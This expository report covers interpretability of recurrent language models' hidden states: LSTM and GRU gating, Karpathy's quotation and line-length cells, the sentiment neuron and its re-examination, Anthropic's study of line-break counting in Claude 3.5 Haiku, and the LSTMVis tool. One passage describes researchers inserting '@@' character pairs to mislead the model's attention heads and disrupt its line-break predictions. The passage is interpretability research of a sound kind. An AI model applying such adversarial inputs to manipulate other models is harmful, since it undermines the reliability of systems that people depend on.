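# What pictures of a recurrent language model's hidden states show about its inductive bias and long-distance structure

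## Recurrent language models, inductive bias and long-distance structure

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads a text one token at a time (a token is a character, a word or a piece of a word) and predicts the next one. It stores what it retains of the text so far in a fixed-length vector, the hidden state, which it recalculates at every token. Since the early 1990s, researchers have plotted these vectors to find out what a network has learned, especially how it handles related parts of a text that are far apart. Some also draw conclusions about a whole type of network from plots of a single one, but those conclusions need separate evidence.

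### The model, its loss and its gates

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of $L$. The formula doesn't include the hidden state, so two networks with very different hidden states have the same loss if their predictions match. This is one reason to examine the hidden states.

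A recurrent model computes its predictions in two steps:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector representing the current token, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $F$ is the same function at every step. Each coordinate of $h_t$ is called a unit. $W h_t + b$ gives one score per possible token, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) describe their models in this form in *LSTMVis* and add that it remained unclear exactly how a given model represents long-distance relationships.

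The simplest choice of $F$ gives the plain recurrent neural network, or RNN:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

Recurrent language models are hard to train on long-distance dependencies. For a model to learn that an early token matters for a late prediction, backpropagation has to pass a gradient back through all the steps between them, and each step multiplies the gradient by another matrix of derivatives. Over many steps, the product tends to vanish or explode.

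Long short-term memory, the LSTM, dates from 1997 and eases the problem of vanishing gradients with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$. In the version that Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, use, leaving out the constant terms, the update is

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i[x_t; h_{t-1}]), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f[x_t; h_{t-1}]), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[x_t; h_{t-1}]), \quad g_t = \tanh(W_g[x_t; h_{t-1}])$$

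$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old cell value survives. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$, whose entries lie between −1 and 1, the network adds to it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state shows in $h_t$, and so how much of it can affect the current prediction. A cell with $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0 simply holds its value. If the input gate opens for one step at each bracket, with a positive candidate for an opening bracket and a negative one for a closing bracket, the cell keeps a running count.

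The addition in the middle of the update helps training because the gradient along the direct path from $c_t$ back to $c_{t-1}$ is only multiplied by $f_t$. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the gradient remains after 100 steps, while at 0.9 about 0.003% remains.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a later and simpler design without a separate cell state:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r[x_t; h_{t-1}]), \quad z_t = \sigma(W_z[x_t; h_{t-1}])$$

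$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_g (r_t \odot h_{t-1})), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ sets how far the state moves from its old value towards the candidate. (Some papers swap $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.) When Karpathy and colleagues trained all three designs with nearly equal numbers of parameters, the LSTM and the GRU clearly beat the plain RNN overall, and neither consistently beat the other.

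Even with gates, a backward pass through a whole book would take too much memory. Programmers therefore truncate it by cutting the text into stretches of fixed length and stopping the gradient at each boundary, though they usually carry the last hidden state forward into the next stretch. Karpathy and colleagues used stretches of 100 characters, so no gradient connected a closing quotation mark with an opening one 150 characters earlier. Yet one cell of their LSTM stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters. They suggest, but did not test, that such cells develop on shorter passages and then carry over to longer ones. If they are right, the network applied a rule over longer distances than its training could directly enforce.

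### Long-distance structure

Long-distance structure is a dependence between tokens separated by a variable, possibly large, number of other tokens. This report uses two examples throughout. The first is a closing bracket that has to match an opening one. In `if (size(x) > 3)`, the last bracket closes the one after `if`, and there is a complete inner pair between them. The second is subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A writer can put any number of words between "keys" and "are", as in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall by the back door are".

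Agreement and bracket matching require the network to remember different things. For agreement, it has to remember whether the subject is singular or plural while it reads other nouns that may differ in number. With one kind of bracket, it has to remember how many are still open. With several kinds, it also has to remember their order, because in `([` the square bracket must close before the round one.

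A model with a fixed window cannot do either in general. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) points out that bigram models, which predict each word from the single word before it, miss long-distance dependences no matter what text they learn from. A longer window still misses any dependence that extends beyond it. Karpathy and colleagues found a similar limit on *War and Peace*. A model that looked up the preceding characters in a table of counts had a loss of 2.399 with one character of context, 1.194 with seven and 1.195 with twenty, while their best recurrent network reached 1.077. Some of that gap may not come from longer memory, since a table of counts treats similar contexts as unrelated, whereas a neural network can pool what it learns from them.

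### What a network learned and what its design favours

Any finite set of examples is consistent with more than one rule, so the rule a learner adopts depends on the learner. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) makes this point, citing Mitchell (1980). Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its training data equally well. For example, many curves pass through three points that lie on a line, but linear regression always returns the line. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes a neural network's inductive bias to its architecture, its training algorithm and the treatment of its training data.

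Suppose that a network learns from just two strings, `().` and `(()).`, where the full stop marks the end. At least two rules fit them:

- Counting rule: put the full stop as soon as there are as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Two-case rule: if the string begins with two opening brackets, put the full stop after the second closing bracket, and otherwise after the first.

Both rules make the same predictions throughout the training strings, so they have the same training loss. They differ on `((())).`, where the counting rule puts the full stop after the third closing bracket and the two-case rule puts it after the second, one bracket too early.

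Suppose a trained network has a unit whose activation goes up a step at each opening bracket and down a step at each closing one. On the training strings, a plot of this unit fits both rules, because the two-case rule also has to distinguish one opening bracket from two. A plot for `((()))` is more useful, because if the unit rises to a third level and the full stop comes in the right place, that is decent evidence that this network counts.

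A plot of one network's hidden states is very little evidence about the design. If we trained twenty more networks that differed only in their random initial weights, all twenty might count, or only two might; the plot is compatible with either result. If the training data had included `((())).`, the two-case rule would have raised the loss, and a network might have counted because the data ruled out the alternative, whatever its design favoured. A claim about what one network learned needs evidence from that network, but showing what a design favours requires training many networks on data that leave the choice open and checking which rule they learn.

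Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used tasks whose training examples were deliberately ambiguous. Among other things, they compared hierarchical rules, which refer to how a sequence nests, with linear rules, which refer only to its order. Subject-verb agreement can be ambiguous in the same way. "The keys are" and "The key to the cabinet is" fit both the rule that the verb agrees with the head of the subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The rules give different verbs only when the head and the nearest noun differ in number, as in "The keys to the cabinet", where the first rule gives "are" and the second gives "is".

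Networks with the same architecture can generalise very differently. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) trained the same architectures repeatedly on a syntactic task, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. For simple recurrent networks with an attention mechanism, accuracy on the first word of the output ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across runs when tested on sentences that required generalisation. Plotting the hidden states of only the best or only the worst of these networks would therefore give a badly wrong idea of the architecture.

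### Recurrent networks and transformers in 2026

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, also computes hidden states, one per position in each layer. At every position, the attention mechanism forms a query, compares it with a stored key for each earlier position, and averages the stored values, weighted by how well the keys match. Those keys and values stay available for as long as the text is in use, so no single vector has to carry the whole past. A recurrent network must keep a record of an open bracket in $h_t$ until the closing one is due. A transformer can instead retrieve that information from the bracket's original position, so a plot of its hidden state just before the closing bracket may show no trace of the open one. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness of recurrent networks at retrieving details from a long context to their fixed-size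 state, which has to compress all the past tokens that a transformer would store separately.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that an ordinary attention layer in their 7-billion-parameter configuration stores 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while one of their recurrent layers stores 1.05 MiB for a text of any length. Their model has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compare this hybrid with a closely matched transformer, token by token. The transformer had lower loss when closing a bracket or tag, at every distance between 32 and 1,024 positions from where it was opened. The hybrid did better at identifying which of two people or things had a certain attribute. Which design has the advantage therefore depends on more than distance. Because the hybrid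 also has attention layers, the comparison probably understates how far a purely recurrent model would trail on brackets.

The recurrent layers in these models are not LSTMs. In an LSTM a nonlinear function stands between each state and the next, which forces training to proceed one token after another. State-space models and their relatives, together known as linear recurrent networks, drop that nonlinearity. Their state is a matrix, and in the general form that Mishra and colleagues give, the update is

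$$H_t = H_{t-1}A(x_t) + B(x_t)$$

where both $A$ and $B$ may depend on the current token but not on the state. Linear steps can be grouped in any order, so a computer can work out the states for a whole text in parallel. The restriction has a price, since some choices of $A$ leave the model unable to follow a long series of swaps among a few objects, which a nonlinear network can do. Development continues: *Mamba-3* (2026) presents a new state-space model, with a richer update than its predecessors, for use alone or alongside attention.

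In the models now in use, recurrence mostly appears alongside attention. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) catalogued publicly documented releases up to 22 September 2026 and classed 17 of the 27 from 2026 as hybrids, up from 9 of 25 in the previous two years. That count includes models that only mix kinds of attention. Of the eleven leading open-weight models they list separately, five have recurrent layers, and all eleven keep some way of looking up individual earlier tokens. The survey comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for three of the five, and the team chose the releases by hand, so the shares are a rough guide.

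It is harder to say whether hybrids are better models as well as more efficient ones. Merrill and colleagues report that their hybrid matched the accuracy of its transformer counterpart on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens, although it did worse on code at the end of the main training run. These are the developers' own figures. Hybrids also make plots of hidden states harder to interpret, because the recurrent state is only part of the model's memory, and a dependence missing from that state may be carried by the attention layers.

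The LSTM and the GRU have had a modest revival. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treat all the steps of a nonlinear network as one system of equations and solve it in parallel by repeated approximation. They trained adapted LSTMs and GRUs of 7 billion parameters this way, and report perplexity comparable to that of transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size. Mishra and colleagues object that the method is practical only when each unit's update ignores the previous values of the other units, which removes much of the network's expressive power. They also object that nobody can know in advance how many rounds of approximation a new design will need. Danieli and colleagues found three rounds sufficient for every network they considered, but accept that a new design would have to be checked. In Mishra and colleagues' own experiments, nonlinear networks with an ordinary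 vector as state scored about 20 points lower than linear ones on retrieval tasks. They attribute this more to the small size of the state than to the nonlinearity.

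## Following single units along a text

The simplest picture of a hidden state follows one unit. A researcher runs the trained model over a passage, records the unit's activation at every character, and prints the passage with each character coloured by that number. If the activation is high inside quotations and low everywhere else, readers can see the pattern at a glance. Because the picture includes the text, they can also check a proposed interpretation against the next paragraph. The picture leaves out the model's predictions and its other units, of which there are often hundreds or thousands.

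### Readable cells in prose and code

The classic examples come from Karpathy and colleagues, who trained character-level models on two texts. *War and Peace* has about 3.3 million characters of almost entirely plain English, and the source code of the Linux kernel has about 6.2 million characters, with many brackets, comments and indented blocks. The networks had one, two or three layers, each with its own hidden state, and each layer after the first read the output of the layer below. The pictures show single coordinates of the cell state, called cells, from the best LSTM for each text.

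The colour shows $\tanh(c_t)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. This reflects what the cell has stored before the output gate acts, so even a bright blue cell has no effect on the prediction at that character if its output gate is shut.

Several cells were easy to interpret. One started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotations, inside the brackets after an `if`, or inside comments and strings. In the kernel code, activation also grew with the depth of indentation. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training cut the gradient off at 100. A forget gate must stay very close to 1 to hold a value that long without new input. At 0.99, only about 10% of the value would remain after 230 characters.

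Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was saturated. They called a gate right-saturated when its activation was above 0.9 and left-saturated when it was below 0.1. They calculated the fraction of time each gate spent in each state on the test text, then plotted each gate as a point with the two fractions as its coordinates. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, and the researchers describe their cells as nearly perfect integrators, since they keep adding to a value that hardly decays. No forget gate was shut all the time, so no cell worked from the current input alone. No output gate was permanently open or permanently shut either, so every cell had some chance to affect the predictions.

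Most gates in the higher layers were nearly always close to 0 or 1, but those in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. In a three-layer GRU, the first layer's update gates rarely fell below 0.1, so that layer kept overwriting its old state and relied mainly on the current input. Karpathy and colleagues found the same contrast between layers in all their models and could not explain it.

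The gate plots make a long-lived quotation cell plausible, but they don't confirm it. The threshold of 0.9 is low, since a gate that stays at 0.91 counts as saturated even though the cell loses nearly all of its stored value within 100 characters. The paper also doesn't identify which points in the plot belong to the coloured cells.

The coloured passages are also hand-picked. Karpathy and colleagues call the quotation and comment cells reliable but give no error rate, such as how often the quotation cell is off in the middle of a quotation. The LSTMVis paper reports that most units are much harder to read. Even a clean picture can fit more than one rule. Dialogue in a novel is full of "I" and "you", so a cell that responded to those words would colour many of the same stretches as a cell that responded to quotation marks. Telling the two apart would require unusual cases, such as a quoted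 military order with no "I" or "you" in it.

### Long memory in the predictions

Coloured text cannot show whether a network uses distant context when it predicts. Karpathy and colleagues tested this separately by comparing their recurrent networks with models that use only a fixed number of preceding characters. The strongest fixed-context model on the kernel code was a 20-gram model, a table of counts with 20 characters of context and a correction for sequences absent from its training data.

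| Test loss | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 20-gram model | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

The recurrent networks predicted both texts better than the 20-gram model, although the largest network took up 11 megabytes and the 20-gram model 3 gigabytes. Karpathy and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the networks remember more than 20 characters, because the n-gram model's correction for unseen sequences was designed for words and may suit characters badly. On the kernel code, the n-gram model was also still improving as its window grew, from 0.933 with nine characters to 0.889 with twenty, so a longer window might have closed part of the gap.

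On the kernel code, the LSTM improved most over the 20-gram model on whitespace, brackets and the other characters that organise a C program. On *War and Peace*, it had a clear advantage on the carriage return, which ends a line roughly every 70 characters. For most of a line, a 20-character window doesn't reach back to the previous line break, so the 20-gram model cannot determine how long the line already is. The line-length cell appears to hold this information.

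The best of these tests concerns the closing brace, `}`, which ends a block of C code and may come hundreds of characters after the opening brace. Karpathy and colleagues sorted the closing braces in the test text by distance from their opening braces and averaged the probability that the LSTM and the 20-gram model each gave to the closing brace. Up to 20 characters, where the opening brace was within both models' context, the LSTM was only slightly better. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's average stayed roughly level, at the probability that can be reached from local clues alone. The LSTM's lead increased up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

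So the LSTM was using information from more than 20 characters back, though less reliably as the distance grew. That information may have been indentation rather than the opening brace. Programmers indent the contents of a block, so the indentation of earlier lines also shows that a block is open, and a network that tracked indentation could produce much the same curve.

Karpathy and colleagues also tracked the LSTM during its first three passes through the training text. They measured how far its predictions diverged from those of small feed-forward networks, each of which saw a fixed window of characters. The LSTM was at first most similar to the network with a one-character window, then to those with two, three and four characters, in that order. This fits the suggestion that the quotation cell developed on short quotations and then carried over to longer ones. But the comparison covers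 windows of only a few characters, and the same pattern may not hold for the step from 100 characters to 230.

Finally, they sorted the errors of their best LSTM on *War and Peace*, counting a character as an error when the model gave it a probability below 0.5. That was the case for 42% of the test characters. They then removed errors group by group:

- 18% of the errors were on characters that at least one count-based model with a window of up to nine characters got right.
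- 6% fell inside words that had already occurred in the recent text, up to 5,000 characters back.
- 9% involved words that were rare in the training text.
- 37% came directly after a space, a quotation mark or a newline, where the model mostly has to choose a new word.

The shares depend somewhat on the order of removal. The repeated words are the most interesting group for long-distance structure. If the LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed again at the next "Mary", with nearly the same pattern of errors, although the first mention should have made the second easier. Apparently it could track an open quotation over a couple of hundred characters but still fail to retain a name.

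A lower loss can come from better use of nearby text, without any longer memory. The large LSTM had 26 times as many parameters as the small one it was compared with, and made about 44,000 fewer errors. A window of nine characters would have been enough to avoid some 36,000 of those errors, so most of the improvement from size was local.

These tests, especially the brace test, are good evidence that the LSTM used distant context, but they don't show which cells carried it. The network might have predicted line ends from a dozen other units, with the line-length cell as a by-product. An ablation could settle this by holding the cell at its average value while the model processes text and checking whether only the predictions of line ends get worse. Karpathy and colleagues report no such test for any of the cells they display.

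### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) later did intervene on a single unit, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte at a time. They then ran labelled reviews through it and trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the final cell state. Training pushed the classifier's weights towards zero for units that didn't help, and one unit stood out as a predictor of sentiment.

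On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the final values of this unit formed two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the sentiment information that the model kept. They regarded it as a scaled-up version of the quotation and line-length cells that Karpathy and colleagues had found.

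Their coloured reviews show the unit's value rising with praise and falling with complaints. They drew the six reviews at random from a set of 100 with high contrast, so the pictures show the unit at its clearest.

The intervention is better evidence. Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced mostly complaints. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, and one opened with "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They print samples and give no score, but the unit clearly affects what the model writes, which nobody had shown for the cells of 2015.

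Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the released model and questioned the claim that the sentiment unit holds nearly all of the sentiment information. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. They used IMDB and three sets of short reviews: SST and MR (films) and CR (products).

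| Accuracy (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Without the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these did better than the sentiment unit alone. Using 100 units gave these classifiers an advantage, but they should still have done worse if the other units held almost no information about sentiment.

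Radford and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow from their figures. If 4,095 further units add only 0.58 points, they may contain nothing about sentiment, or they may contain much the same information as the sentiment unit. The results without the unit support the second explanation. IMDB was also the most favourable of the four collections for a single-unit interpretation. The unit alone scored 0.8 points below the full set on IMDB, but about 3 points below it on the short reviews.

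The newer results don't contradict the intervention result. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, after the language model had read the whole review with the unit in place. Their result shows that the final state contains the same information elsewhere. To test whether the model would have written the same reviews without the unit, they would have had to switch it off while the model was running. On current evidence, the sentiment unit influences the output and is one of many places where sentiment can be read.

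In another experiment, they added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review. Accuracy with the full final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word did little damage, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30%. When they averaged the cell state over the whole review instead of taking its last value, accuracy on SST stayed at 89.13%. The final state mostly reflects what the model has just read. This agrees with Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as an estimate of local sentiment, and with their remark that on long documents the model concentrates on the last few sentences. Someone who saw only the unit's final values might think it rates the whole review, when it behaves more like a running estimate of sentiment.

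Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the model from scratch and again found one dominant sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign. Radford and colleagues had suggested that the LSTM's gates, which multiply each coordinate separately, may encourage a network to align a concept with a single coordinate. A couple of networks trained on the same kind of reviews are too few to establish this as an inductive bias.

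Work on later language models has moved from single units to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the case where all but one of the weights are zero. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that one direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks, and their interventions show that it affects the output. If sentiment in the 2017 network also lay along a direction with weight on many units, a random hundred units would capture a good part of it, as Donnelly and Roegiest observed.

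### The line-length cell and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The line-length cell has a much more closely studied counterpart. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how the company's transformer Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model had usually inferred the width and broke the lines in the right places.

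Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text is harder than it looks, because the model reads tokens of varying length and its input doesn't include their character counts. It has to add up the characters since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it don't fit, so the model should predict a newline.

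For their main plot, they took the model's vector at each token after the second layer and averaged it over all tokens at the same position in a line. This gave 150 average vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150. They looked for the directions in which these vectors differ most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation, and within them the 150 points formed a twisting curve, something like a helix, along which the count rises steadily.

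They had first noticed the count through features, which are directions that a separate algorithm extracts from a model's activations. Each feature is active on only some tokens. Ten features tracked the position in the line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges grew wider further along the line. At most positions two neighbouring features were active together, and their relative strength gave the position on the curve.

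Gurnee and colleagues then tested the plot by intervention. When they set the six-dimensional part of the vector to zero, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a random part of the same size served as the comparison. In the "aluminum" example they also replaced the count, subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another:

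$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c}$$

Here $a$ is the model's vector at the last token and $\mu_c$ is the average vector for count $c$. The researchers made the corresponding change at the token before that. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to find a way to fool the model. Some of the attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that attend to the previous newline also respond to `@@`, which marks the start of a passage in files that list changes to code. When they inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the newline properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs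 that occur in code or as separators.

A text coloured by one of the ten features would have shown none of this. It would have been bright for a stretch in the middle of each line and dark elsewhere, and a reader might have labelled the feature "middle of the line" or "wrapped text". Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines but could not tell them apart by reading examples. They could distinguish the features only after measuring them on artificially wrapped text, where they knew the count at every token.

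They give two reasons why the model doesn't keep the count as a single number, one of which is precision. To separate 150 counts along a straight line, the model would need either very large values or very small steps. Transformers rescale their vectors between layers, which squeezes the large values together. On a curve, all 150 points can be about the same distance from the origin and still lie well apart.

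The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. A simplified version in two dimensions shows how a curve helps. Put count $i$ at the point $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ on a circle, with $\omega$ small enough that the counts don't go all the way round, and put width $k$ on the same circle. If an attention head turns the width back by $\epsilon$ steps and takes the inner product with the count, the result is

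$$\cos\big(\omega(k-\epsilon-i)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. With one number for each quantity, the corresponding operation multiplies the count by the width, and the product simply grows with both, with no peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that turn the curve in this way. Several of them work together with different offsets, because one head alone would, for instance, confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.

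A linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the same model's activations, explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. Such a probe finds one direction along which the count rises, and it fits well even if the points also curve through five others. Gurnee and colleagues began the project with probes of this kind and report that the attempt turned out poorly.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* later applied the same set-up to openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model places newlines. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer on text of one fixed width. The ordered arrangement of counts emerged fairly abruptly, when the model began to break lines accurately.

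The reading of the 2015 line-length cell could still be right. The lines of *War and Peace* all ended after roughly 70 characters, so the LSTM could learn one fixed limit and didn't have to compare the count with a width that changes from text to text. A single falling value may be enough for that. It would be a coarse measure, though, because spreading 70 characters over the range from +1 to −1 leaves a step of about 0.03 per character, and other cells may well have helped. An LSTM trained on text of many widths would be a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku, since it too would have to store a width and compare the count with it.

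## Selecting a hidden-state pattern and matching it across a corpus

A researcher who colours a text by one unit first has to find an interesting unit among hundreds, then find more passages to check it on. LSTMVis, an interactive program, automates both searches. The user marks a phrase, and the program lists the units that are active throughout it, then searches the corpus for other passages in which many of the same units are active. If the marked phrase and the matching passages are all quotations, those units may well track quotations. Strobelt and colleagues released the program in June 2016 and published the final version of their paper in 2018.

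### How LSTMVis selects and ranks

The upper half of the screen plots each unit's activation as a line, with the text along the horizontal axis. An early prototype used a heatmap with one row per unit. Strobelt and colleagues dropped it because readers judge values less well from colour than from position, and because a heatmap draws attention to neighbouring rows even though the order of the units is arbitrary.

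The user drags across a phrase and sets a threshold $\ell$. If the phrase runs from token $a$ to token $b$, the selected set is

$$S_1 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

where $c$ numbers the units. In an LSTM, $h$ can stand for either of the two memory vectors, and Strobelt and colleagues found the cell state easier to work with. The user can also require the units to be off, meaning below $\ell$, at the token just before the phrase, the token just after it, or both. This removes units that are active nearly everywhere and keeps those that switch on or off at the edges of the phrase.

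For every candidate passage in the corpus, the program builds a set $S_2$ with the same rule and threshold. It ranks the candidates by the size of the overlap, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. It breaks ties in favor of the candidate with the smaller union $|S_1 \cup S_2|$, which has fewer units outside $S_1$, and breaks any remaining ties by length. A corpus often has more than a million tokens, so the program scores only passages in which some minimum number of the selected units are above the threshold.

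The lower half of the screen lists the top 50 matches, with each token shaded by how many of the selected units are on. Users can load annotations, such as parts of speech, and see them beside the matches. The ranking doesn't use the annotations, so it is informative if the matches all have the same grammatical label.

Here is a made-up example with five units and a threshold of 0.3. Each entry gives a unit's activation just before the passage, its lowest activation inside the passage, and its activation just after. A unit is on throughout the passage if the middle number is at least 0.3.

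| Unit | Selected phrase | Passage P | Passage Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, **0.7**, 0.0 | 0.1, **0.6**, 0.1 | 0.0, **0.7**, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2, **0.5**, 0.1 | 0.5, **0.6**, 0.1 | 0.1, **0.4**, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6, **0.6**, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1, **0.5**, 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1, −0.8, 0.0 | 0.1, −0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 |

Without any condition on the neighbouring tokens, $S_1 = \{1,2,3\}$. Passage P has $\{1,2\}$ and passage Q has $\{1,2,4\}$, so each shares two units with the selection. P ranks first because its union with the selection has three members, while Q's has four.

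Now suppose the user also requires the units to be off both before and after the phrase. Unit 3 was already on before the phrase, so it drops out of the selection, leaving $S_1 = \{1,2\}$. In P, unit 2 was also on beforehand, so P keeps only $\{1\}$. Q keeps $\{1,2,4\}$. Q now shares two units with the selection and P shares one, so the extra condition alone has reversed their ranking.

LSTMVis ignores unit 5 because it matches only on high values. The unit falls to −0.8 in the selected phrase and in P but stays near zero in Q, so it may carry exactly the information the user wants. A network can store information as a low value just as well as a high one, as the flipped sign of the retrained sentiment unit showed.

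The words "for all" in the definition matter most for long-distance structure. Lengthening a phrase can only remove units from the basic set. If the user marks a quotation of 200 characters, only units that stay above the threshold for all 200 remain in the set. Requiring units to be off on both sides of the quotation then removes those that are always on. This is a good way to find a unit like the quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues displayed. It fails if one unit carries the information in the first half of the quotation and another in the second, because neither is on throughout.

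The list of matches also shows only whether passages with the pattern have the property, not how many passages have the property without the pattern. Fifty matches could all be noun phrases even if the pattern were absent from most noun phrases in the corpus. The list also doesn't show how many noun phrases would have appeared by chance.

### Brackets, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the program on an artificial language where they knew the right answer. Its strings consist of brackets and the digits 0 to 4. The brackets always match and nest at most four levels deep, and every digit gives the nesting depth at its position, so `0(1(22)1)0` is a valid string. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol and then looked at its cell states.

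In the plot, the hidden states changed mostly at brackets. The researchers selected an opening bracket followed by a 4, where the string enters level four, its deepest level. Several units were on throughout both this selection and other nearby stretches at level four, including an empty pair of brackets and a run of three 4s. The empty pair is the most informative match because it contains no digit, so those units were not simply responding to the symbol 4.

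This is the clearest case of long-distance structure among their examples, since any number of symbols can come between an opening bracket and its partner. But each digit gives the current depth, so the network only has to remember the last digit and the brackets after it. It needs a longer memory only where many brackets come between digits. Because the nesting is at most four levels deep, the example also can't show whether the network counts or treats each depth as a separate case.

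Strobelt and colleagues trained a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated *Wall Street Journal* text. They selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", keeping only units that switched off when the network reached "improvement". All the matches they show are noun phrases, which vary in length and first word. When they selected a stretch that began with "has invited" and left the end open, the matches were the beginnings of verb phrases.

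To check the pattern outside the program, they then computed the set of active units for every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the treebank and treated each set as a vector. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variation, to plot the phrases in two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups. This is better evidence than the two searches because it uses all the annotated phrases, not just the best 50 matches.

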